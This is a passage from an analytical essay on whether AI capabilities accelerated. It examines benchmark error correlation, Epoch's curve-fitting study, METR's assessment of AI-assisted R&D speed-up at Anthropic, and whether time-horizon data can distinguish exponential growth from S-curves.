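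Several studies have found that benchmarks overlap heavily. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculated how many separate dimensions a set of scores contains. If the principal components account for shares λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the variation between models, the effective number of dimensions is

1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The effective number of components is 1 when a single component explains everything and 2 when two components contribute equally. It was 1.7 for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Two of those benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96 with each other. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that after only 12 of 54 benchmarks had been chosen, every remaining one had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12.

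These results show that someone who wants to rank models could run fewer benchmarks. They do not show that the benchmarks share errors, because scores should also correlate if one ability drives them. Similarly, ten outdoor thermometers might agree because they all measure the same weather accurately or because they all hang on a sunny wall and read too high, and you could not tell which from the readings alone.

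What matters for the trend is the correlation between the errors, ρ. Suppose n benchmarks each give an estimate of the growth rate, all with the same error variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, whereas for independent errors it would be s²/n. The benchmarks are therefore worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. METR's comparison across domains used nine benchmarks. If ρ is 0.3, they count as about 2.6 independent measures, and if it is 0.7, as about 1.4. Adding more barely helps, because at ρ = 0.7 even an unlimited number would count as only 1.43.

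If each benchmark's estimate of the growth rate were typically off by 30%, the average of nine benchmarks with independent errors would be off by about 10%. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) were 0.3, the average would be off by about 18%, and if it were 0.7, by about 26%.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI benchmarks. Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 is for scores and mostly reflects real differences between models, so it is not an estimate of ρ. The spread between benchmarks does not reveal ρ either, because a shared error would shift all nine growth rates by the same amount and leave the gaps between them unchanged.

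Researchers could estimate ρ by building a second, cleaner version of each benchmark, with new private tasks of the same kind, careful human grading and a fixed budget. The difference between a model's results on the two versions would estimate the original's error. Researchers could then check whether the original benchmarks tend to overstate progress for the same generations of models. Another way would be to change one shared choice at a time, such as internet access, and rerun every model on every benchmark. If all the growth rates fell by similar amounts, that choice would be a source of correlated error.

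Both methods need far more complete results than developers publish. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compared 12 benchmarks. The published scores were too sparse even to calculate how the benchmarks vary together, so the researchers had to run the missing tests themselves.

### The same problem in schools

Education researchers have long tried to measure growth with tests that get harder over time. Scores on third-grade and fourth-grade tests are not comparable, so researchers use vertical scaling to put them on a common scale, as Briggs explains in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*. The two tests typically share some questions. If each has 50 questions and 15 are the same, the pupils' results on those 15 show how much harder the second test is. Researchers then link the fourth grade to the fifth, and so on. Epoch links old and new benchmarks in a similar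 way, through models tested on both.

Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling to the Creation of a Vertical Score Scale*, built eight scales from the same Colorado reading tests by combining two item response models, two ways of linking the grades and two ways of estimating pupils' ability, all defensible. The choice of scale hardly changed the order of the schools, but it did change the precision of the estimates.

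The shape of growth is less reliable than the order. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared vertical scales from 16 American states. Growth slowed in higher grades in 15 states for reading and in 14 for mathematics. In mathematics, the average gain fell from 0.53 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.33 between grades 7 and 8. But the states differed widely. In reading, the gain between grades 7 and 8 ranged from zero to 0.66 standard deviations.

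The agreement that growth slows is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the scales came from the same testing companies, which often used the same linking questions. In two states, pupils in a higher grade had a lower average than those in the grade below, so the states adjusted the scores to follow a smooth curve. Dadey and Briggs point out that if such adjustments are allowed, a state could produce any pattern of growth it wanted. The linking method can therefore determine whether pupils' progress seems to speed up or slow down.

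Lewis considers vertical scaling the closest human parallel to the ECI but thinks the ECI's task is harder. Thousands of pupils may answer hundreds of questions on a school test, whereas the ECI treats each benchmark as a single question and has far fewer test-takers. The evidence from school tests is a reason to trust the ECI's ranking of models more than any change it shows in their rate of progress. That evidence applies less directly to METR, whose scale is based on how long people take to complete tasks.

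### Tests that do not share the errors

Better test designs can remove some of the shared errors. Private tasks protect against leaked answers. On FrontierMath, the comparison of problems OpenAI could see with those it could not showed no sign that access had helped. Tasks newer than the models also help. In the January 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 51.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 43.8%, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so its training data could not have included anything published in January.

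A test built before the models it measures has a different advantage, because its designers cannot have chosen tasks to suit those models. The METR researcher reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR published its original study. At the original doubling time of about seven months, they would have grown by a factor of 2.4. Growth therefore sped up on tasks that METR had chosen before these models existed. The models' developers may still have trained them on similar tasks.

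When every model has the same token limit, a larger budget can't be mistaken for a better model. AISI's cybersecurity trend comes from models tested this way, so larger budgets cannot explain it. Outside evaluators can also test every model under the same conditions, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* does, but they cannot fix a faulty or leaked test this way. Vals AI used the same scaffold for its three leading models on SWE-bench Verified, and all three scored above 96%.

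Private tasks, fixed budgets and outside evaluators do not eliminate automatic scoring. Replacing it requires people to judge the work, as in OpenAI's GDPval, where professionals write private tasks in their own fields and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive, which helps to explain why most benchmarks still use programs to score answers.

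## Did progress speed up, or did the tests change?

Epoch and METR have both found that AI progress sped up in 2024. In November 2026, METR reported that progress at one company, Anthropic, had sped up further since October 2025. In each case, either the models began to improve faster or the measurement changed at about the same time.

### Epoch's search for an acceleration

The main evidence for 2024 comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which uses four measures. Two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch built the other two with item response models, one from mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and one from WeirdML V2, a newer version of the set of unusual machine-learning problems. Steady progress gives a straight line on all four measures, so for the time horizon, an acceleration means a shorter doubling time.

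Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, where t is the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | How progress behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet | Constant rate, or one change of rate |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rate rises, but more and more slowly |
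| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rate rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rate multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rate becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The last five curves can only steepen, and Epoch did not include an S-shaped curve. The comparison was therefore well suited to detecting an acceleration but not a slowdown.

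A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of those that followed. It then added the next model to the data and repeated this. Epoch chose its main measure in advance, which was the root mean square error over the following six months. If a curve predicts 140 and 144 for two models that score 143 and 148, the errors are 3 and 4, and the root mean square error is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5 points.

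The results could also depend on which models are in the data and how often companies release them. Suppose a company splits one large upgrade into ten small ones. The record now has ten data points where it would have had one, although the company has made the same progress. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways:

- Only models that set a new record when they came out.
- The main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
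- The best score available on each day.
- The same daily series, with a straight line drawn between one record and the next, so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

The broad conclusions were the same each time. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

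On any one measure, several of the steepening curves fit almost as well as the reasoning split. Epoch counted a curve among the best if it ranked first in at least 5% of the cases when a single model, or a block covering a tenth of the days, was left out. By this standard, the data support an acceleration but do not establish how large it is or whether it is still going on.

Epoch also had the benefit of hindsight when it chose its candidate curves in 2026. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn the winning one, which has a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first such models that September. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that happened within a few months. Developers started using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning in training, and their models started to write out intermediate reasoning. Epoch's comparison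 cannot show which of these changes mattered.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which progress accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. On WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on training models for such conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a change in the rate of progress.

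### How a sharper test bends a straight line

Lewis offers a different explanation in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, as did the first reasoning models. He calculated that the ECI's benchmarks from 2024 onwards have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones, or about twice without regularisation.

Suppose, for example, that ability rises by one unit a year. The old test has a slope of 1, and the test that replaces it in year 3 has a slope of 2. The analyst doesn't know that the slopes differ and assumes a slope of 1 for both.

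| Year | True ability | Score on old test | Score on new test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 27% | | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | | 50% | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | | 88% | 5 |

The year 3 model takes both tests, and the analyst uses its scores to link them. It scores 12% on the new test, which is −2 in log-odds, so the analyst places that test's difficulty at 3, two units above the model's ability of 1. The true difficulty is 2. The next model scores 50%, so its estimated ability is 3, and the estimate for the one after that is 5. Estimated progress doubles from one unit a year to two when the test changes, although the models improved at the same rate throughout.

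Epoch avoids this mistake in principle, because it estimates a slope for every benchmark, but regularisation may make the correction too small. If newer benchmarks had slopes twice as steep as older ones, but Epoch estimated them as only 1.5 times as steep, steady progress would appear to speed up by a factor of 2/1.5, or 1.33. The ECI's rate rose from 6 to 14 points a year, a factor of 2.3. Dividing that by 1.33 leaves 1.75, so this error would explain only a minor part of the acceleration.

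Lewis is more worried about what the new benchmarks test. Most of them cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Suppose models gain one unit of knowledge and two units of reasoning every year. An index that is three quarters knowledge rises by 1.25 units a year. If new benchmarks make the index three quarters reasoning, it rises by 1.75 units a year, which is 40% faster, even though the models are improving at the same pace as before. Estimating the slopes doesn't correct for this, because Epoch's equation gives each model only one ability.

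Lewis finds some support in Epoch's other measures. WeirdML is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, so nothing about the test changed in 2024, and its line stayed straight. In the mathematics index, only one component, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, dates from before 2024. Its discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than the later components', and the bend in the index looks smaller than in the ECI. Lewis admits that he may be seeing what he wants to see. WeirdML's straight line also fits both his explanation and Epoch's, because it could come from a test that didn't change or from a skill that developers didn't train.

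Lewis calls his case "far from conclusive" and lists several weaknesses. The benchmarks may really have become sharper, and the ECI may be correctly allowing for that. Older benchmarks may also seem less sharp than they are, because most of the tested models are recent and score near the ceiling on them, where slopes are hard to estimate. His comparison uses a single cut-off at the start of 2024, and he had to look up some of the release dates himself.

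### The join in METR's tasks

Lewis suspects that METR's suite has the same flaw, so even if the time horizon sped up at the same time as the ECI, that may not independently confirm the acceleration. He found that progress on the suite speeds up once models can do about a quarter of the tasks. That is roughly where the tasks change from SWAA questions, which take 30 seconds at most, to the longer HCAST tasks.

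HCAST tasks should separate models more sharply because they consist of many steps. Suppose one model gets a single step right 95% of the time and its successor 97%. On a task that requires 20 such steps, the success rate rises from 36% to 54%. In log-odds, the gain is 0.53 on the single step and 0.76 on the whole task, or about 1.4 times as large.

However, this affects the time horizon less than it affects a score, because a steeper curve can cross 50% at the same task length as a shallower one. Sharper tasks distort the time horizon only because METR fits one slope per model across both kinds of task. In an example from Lewis, counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

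That is a weakness in a measure of ability, but 25% is only about 0.4 of a doubling. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would double 3.4 times in two years. At the rate METR measured for the period since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, it would double 5.6 times. Even if the single slope lengthened all the newest models' time horizons by this much and left the older ones correct, it would explain less than a fifth of the difference of 2.2 doublings.

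The timing doesn't fit well either. Lewis's own comparison of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 implies that GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes when OpenAI released it in March 2023, so the best models could already handle tasks longer than the SWAA questions. Yet METR's doubling time is shorter since 2024 (89 days) than since 2023. So at least part of the speed-up seems to have happened on the longer tasks, although the earlier rate is based on few models.

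### What would settle the question

At least three things could explain why progress appeared to speed up in 2024. Models may have started to improve faster at most things, or only at the kind of reasoning that developers began to train, or the new tests may have made steady progress look faster. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could calculate one index from benchmarks released before 2024 and another from newer ones, and test models from before and after the apparent speed-up on both.

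| | Index from older benchmarks | Index from newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| General speed-up | Bends upwards in 2024 | Bends upwards in 2024 |
| Speed-up in reasoning only | Little or no bend | Bends upwards in 2024 |
| Change of tests only | Straight | Straight, but steeper |

The last two rows differ only on the newer benchmarks, where the models of 2022 and 2023 score close to zero. The newest models are near the maximum score on many of the older benchmarks. Lewis did not split the benchmarks this way because the ECI has so few scores that a real break might be lost in the noise. Finding no break on the older benchmarks would therefore be only weak evidence for his account, but a clear break there would be strong evidence against it.

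A single benchmark with a wide range of difficulty would be better, because the same tasks could measure models from 2023 to 2026. WeirdML comes close. Its developers could rerun old and new models with more attempts and outside tools. If the trend line then bent upwards in 2024, Epoch would probably be right that WeirdML's limits on attempts and tools had hidden the acceleration. If it stayed straight, Lewis's explanation would become more plausible.

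The growth of time horizons on software tasks probably did speed up. The effect of the join in METR's suite is too small to explain the change, and the METR researcher quoted earlier found unusually fast growth on tasks that METR had chosen before the newest models existed. It is much less certain that AI progress sped up in general, because the measures that show a speed-up cover much the same subjects.

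A real acceleration can also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* bases its prediction of slower growth in 2026 or 2027 on the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning. If that share is 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it tenfold without spending much more in total, and then almost tenfold again. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. On this view, reasoning models improved quickly because developers were scaling up a method they had hardly used before.

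### A second acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that the slowdown had not arrived at Anthropic by the autumn of 2026. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, staff numbers, the use of AI and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

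According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, METR also saw records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models and how much it spends on running AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR's data include three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

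These models affect the result. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the newer models in its data. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the rate has not changed since.

The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty of one analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not be surprising. If the true figure were near 1.3, there would be much less acceleration to explain.

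### Which years count as normal

METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Infobae also reports that METR thought growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow.

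The 2024 acceleration could produce this problem. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after OpenAI's. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 6 ECI points a year until then and 14 points a year afterwards, the two rates Epoch found for the frontier as a whole. They would have gained about 15 points in the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025, or 9.4 a year. Continuing at 14 points a year would then look like a 1.5-fold acceleration after October 2025, even though the rate had not changed since February.

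If the switch to reasoning models also brought a one-off jump, the earlier period looks better and the apparent acceleration is smaller. With a jump of 4 points, it would be only 1.2-fold. These figures are illustrative, while METR's estimate comes from Anthropic's actual scores. But the calculation shows that the two accelerations may not be separate events.

Epoch's public index is a useful comparison because it covers all developers. The highest score on it rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). If the rate had risen 1.9-fold after GPT-5, the highest score would have reached about 174 by June 2026 instead of 162.5.

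The public index gives no sign that public AI models as a whole have improved faster since late 2025 than in the year before. This does not refute METR's result, because the index tracks whichever company is in the lead, and METR's extra data cover models that the public could not use. Each period is also less than a year long, and the scores are uncertain by a few points, so a moderate acceleration could go unnoticed.

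Revenue figures don't depend on benchmarks, but they can also mislead when the mix of companies changes. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would have raised the combined growth rate even if neither company's growth had sped up.

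Suppose OpenAI starts with ten times Anthropic's revenue, and OpenAI's revenue grows 3.5-fold every year while Anthropic's grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. Similarly, METR's figure for Anthropic and the figure for all developers measure different things.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

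METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, that would make it about 1.2 times as fast without AI assistance. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

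Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and making employees faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor, since research also has to wait for experiments and computing power.

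Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, as a best guess, that if researchers worked four times as fast, AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would therefore require researchers to work more than four times as fast. The post estimated, with low confidence, that Mythos made them only about 1.55 times as fast. METR's result would require that speed-up to have grown a lot since then, unless other causes contributed more than METR thought or the benchmarks overstate the progress.

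METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further gains, and found no evidence of important limits on algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its assessment changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it had little confidence in this conclusion.

### What outsiders can check

The AECI has the same weakness as the three measures that accelerated in Epoch's study. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that messier work may not have sped up. Lewis's objection also applies to an index like this, because new benchmarks can change what it measures. The most direct check would be to recalculate the 1.9 using only benchmarks that Anthropic used before October 2025.

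Outsiders cannot do this, because the scores of the unreleased models are internal. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, and METR's team disagreed about some of the findings. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement for the strongest part of the case.

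Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", and promised a separate analysis by the company.

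The exact factor matters because Anthropic, according to Redwood Research, uses a doubling of the pace of progress as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when it assesses the risks of automated research. An estimate of 1.4 is well below that threshold, while 1.9 is close to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

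## Can the data tell an exponential from other curves?

A speed-up like the one METR reported at Anthropic could be the start of growth that keeps getting faster, or the steep part of an S-curve that will soon level off. Most of this debate is about METR's time horizon, the series people usually call exponential.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

An S-curve with a ceiling K, a midpoint m and an early doubling time T follows the formula

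h(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/T)).

Long before its midpoint, the S-curve is close to an exponential, because the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. Three doublings before the midpoint, it is only 11% below that exponential, and at the midpoint it is half as high. METR's estimate for a single model is usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, so one model's result isn't enough to detect the slowdown before the midpoint, but results from several models might be.

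The ceiling is even harder to estimate. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences in the early part of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

New technologies can hide the slowdown for longer. In the example below, the first technology follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 16. The second arrives later and multiplies the result by a factor that rises from about 1 to 16.

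| Year | First technology | Factor from second | Product | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 15 | 16 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 51 | 64 |
| 8 | 15.1 | 8.5 | 128 | 256 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 13.0 | 205 | 1,024 |

By year 4, the first technology alone is at half the value that steady doubling would give, but the product of the two technologies is only 6% below it. A third technology could extend the apparent exponential again. Airspeed records grew roughly this way, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Three or four generations of engines each improved and then reached a limit. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

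### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply this idea to METR's data. They first fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR's original study had put the midpoint of such a curve far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

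An S-curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling. The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of about two hours, so this fit implies a ceiling of about four hours.

Their second model separates the gains from better base models from the gains from reasoning:

time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

The base and reasoning terms each follow their own curve over time, with sizes set by γ₁ and γ₂. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When both curves are S-shaped, the base curve reaches its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived just as base models had begun to level off, and it kept the total growing. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

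The paper also proves a theorem about a simplified version, in which k technologies multiply together and reach their midpoints at equal intervals. At first the product grows roughly as e^(kx), where x is time, because all k technologies are growing at once. Each one that levels off lowers the growth rate by about 1. With three technologies, the rate falls from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. After the last midpoint, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

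On a logarithmic axis, the theorem's curve bends downwards throughout, whereas METR's series bent upwards in 2024. The model with separate base and reasoning terms can reproduce the upward bend, because its reasoning term adds nothing before the release of o1-preview in September 2024. The theorem assumes that there are only a few technologies and that each has a ceiling, so it doesn't prove that AI progress must level off.

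### How well the curves fit

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted and the measured time horizon.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

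If the time horizons are in minutes, as the size of the errors suggests, the S-curve was typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18.

This measure gives almost all the weight to the newest models. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes is 13.7 minutes, or 188 when squared. A tenfold error on GPT-2's two seconds is 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared, so it counts about 2,000 times less. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, where the tenfold error would count far more than the 10% error. The single S-curve also had an advantage because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise the same error they then used to compare the curves. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

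### What later models showed

The single S-curve failed within weeks. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of nearly five hours, in December 2025, before the paper appeared. On 20 February 2026, two weeks after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, now listed at 12 hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is above the ceiling the curve implies. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart on which the next model released after the analysis misses the projected curve.

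Linear growth, which the paper's conclusion also mentions as a possibility, doesn't fit either. The time horizon rose from about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 12 minutes a month. At that rate, it would have reached 3.5 hours in February 2026.

METR's original exponential, which doubles every seven months, was also too low. Starting from GPT-5, it would have given a time horizon of about four hours in February 2026. The S-curve's failure therefore doesn't support that exponential. The faster exponential since 2023 and a curve that keeps steepening are both closer to the new result.

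METR's series cannot test the paper's main projection, because the two-part model levels off after the summer of 2026 and METR's tasks were already too short by May to measure the best models reliably. Epoch's index provides a partial check. It rose by 12.5 points from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which corresponds to about 2.5 doublings of the time horizon by Epoch's rule of thumb. A four-hour ceiling would have allowed less than one doubling.

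Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, but their own curve was also fragile. They fitted three parameters to 15 data points, and the curve's ceiling depended mainly on the spacing of the last few points. *Position*, a later version for the 2026 ICML conference, still states in its abstract that the midpoint has passed, and calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating forecasts.

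*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on LessWrong, makes a fairer comparison by fitting every curve in the same way. It used an item response model and four curves for the logarithm of the time horizon: a straight line, two that steepen and one that levels off. The data ran to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. All four curves predicted results left out of the fit almost equally well, each with an average squared error of 0.067 on the chance of success. (Always guessing 50% would give 0.25.) But the curve that levels off almost never reached a time horizon of one month, while the other three always did eventually.

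Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original study, replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly steepening curve would fit the whole series best. When the analyst added the older models, the four curves still scored about the same, and none fit the sudden bend in 2024 very well. Several shapes also remained plausible in Epoch's comparison of eight curves, which used other measures too.

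### The case for faster than exponential growth

Doubling times could instead keep shrinking. A fully general AI system could, by definition, complete any task that people can, however long, so it would have no finite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if developers ever build such a system, the time horizon must grow faster than exponentially before then. The METR researcher who wrote about the limits of the time-horizon study considers this a good argument, but adds that there is little data on how fast the doubling time will shrink.

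A small change in the doubling time has a large effect on a long forecast. In the table, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more. The time horizon has to double a little over 14 times to get from 12 hours to 125 years of full-time work, the highest threshold in the range that Lewis attributed to AI Futures.

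| Each doubling takes | Time to reach 125 years |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.6 years |
| The same time | 4.8 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 9.8 years |

In the first case, where doubling times shrink, infinitely many doublings would take 40 months, so the time horizon would become infinite at a fixed date. But the early data hardly differ from those for constant doubling times. After 16 months, the time horizon has doubled five times if doubling times shrink and four times if they stay constant, so the two horizons differ by about a factor of two.

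The AI Futures forecasts have a parameter of this kind, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". According to the METR researcher, changing it can move the forecast date of the first automated coder (roughly, an AI that could take over an AI company's programming) to anywhere between 2028 and 2050. METR's data can barely constrain this parameter, so forecasters must choose its value largely by judgement.

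The argument for an infinite time horizon also depends on what counts as fully general. By METR's method, its skilled contractors had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although that figure is probably too low. Matching one person may therefore not require faster than exponential growth, but matching anything that any person can do would require it. Under Ord's half-life model, an infinite time horizon would require a failure rate of zero, so the system would have to notice and repair nearly all its mistakes.

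Fox suggests in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that very long tasks could become easier to reach, because people might be able to split any problem into year-long pieces. An AI with a one-year time horizon might then already be able to solve everything in its field, and going from one year to two would take much less new ability than going from one hour to two. Nobody can test this with tasks that take 30 hours at most.

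Recent results do not settle the question either. In early 2026, Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview might be the start of an acceleration, but that it was a single data point and could reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic cannot keep repeating.

### How uncertain the newest results are

The newest models have the most influence on whether the curve seems to bend, and their time horizons are the least certain. Lee reports that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To put an upper limit on a time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest ones. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

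Longer tasks reduce this problem. METR reports that when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

METR's March 2026 study of its modelling assumptions tested what else could change the results. It found that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. Other reasonable choices mostly lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models:

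- **The shape of the success curve.** Alternatives to the logistic curve lowered recent estimates by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. Using the same slope for every model gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit.
- **Public tasks.** About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes but changed most other models by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.
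- **Errors in task lengths.** About 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated.

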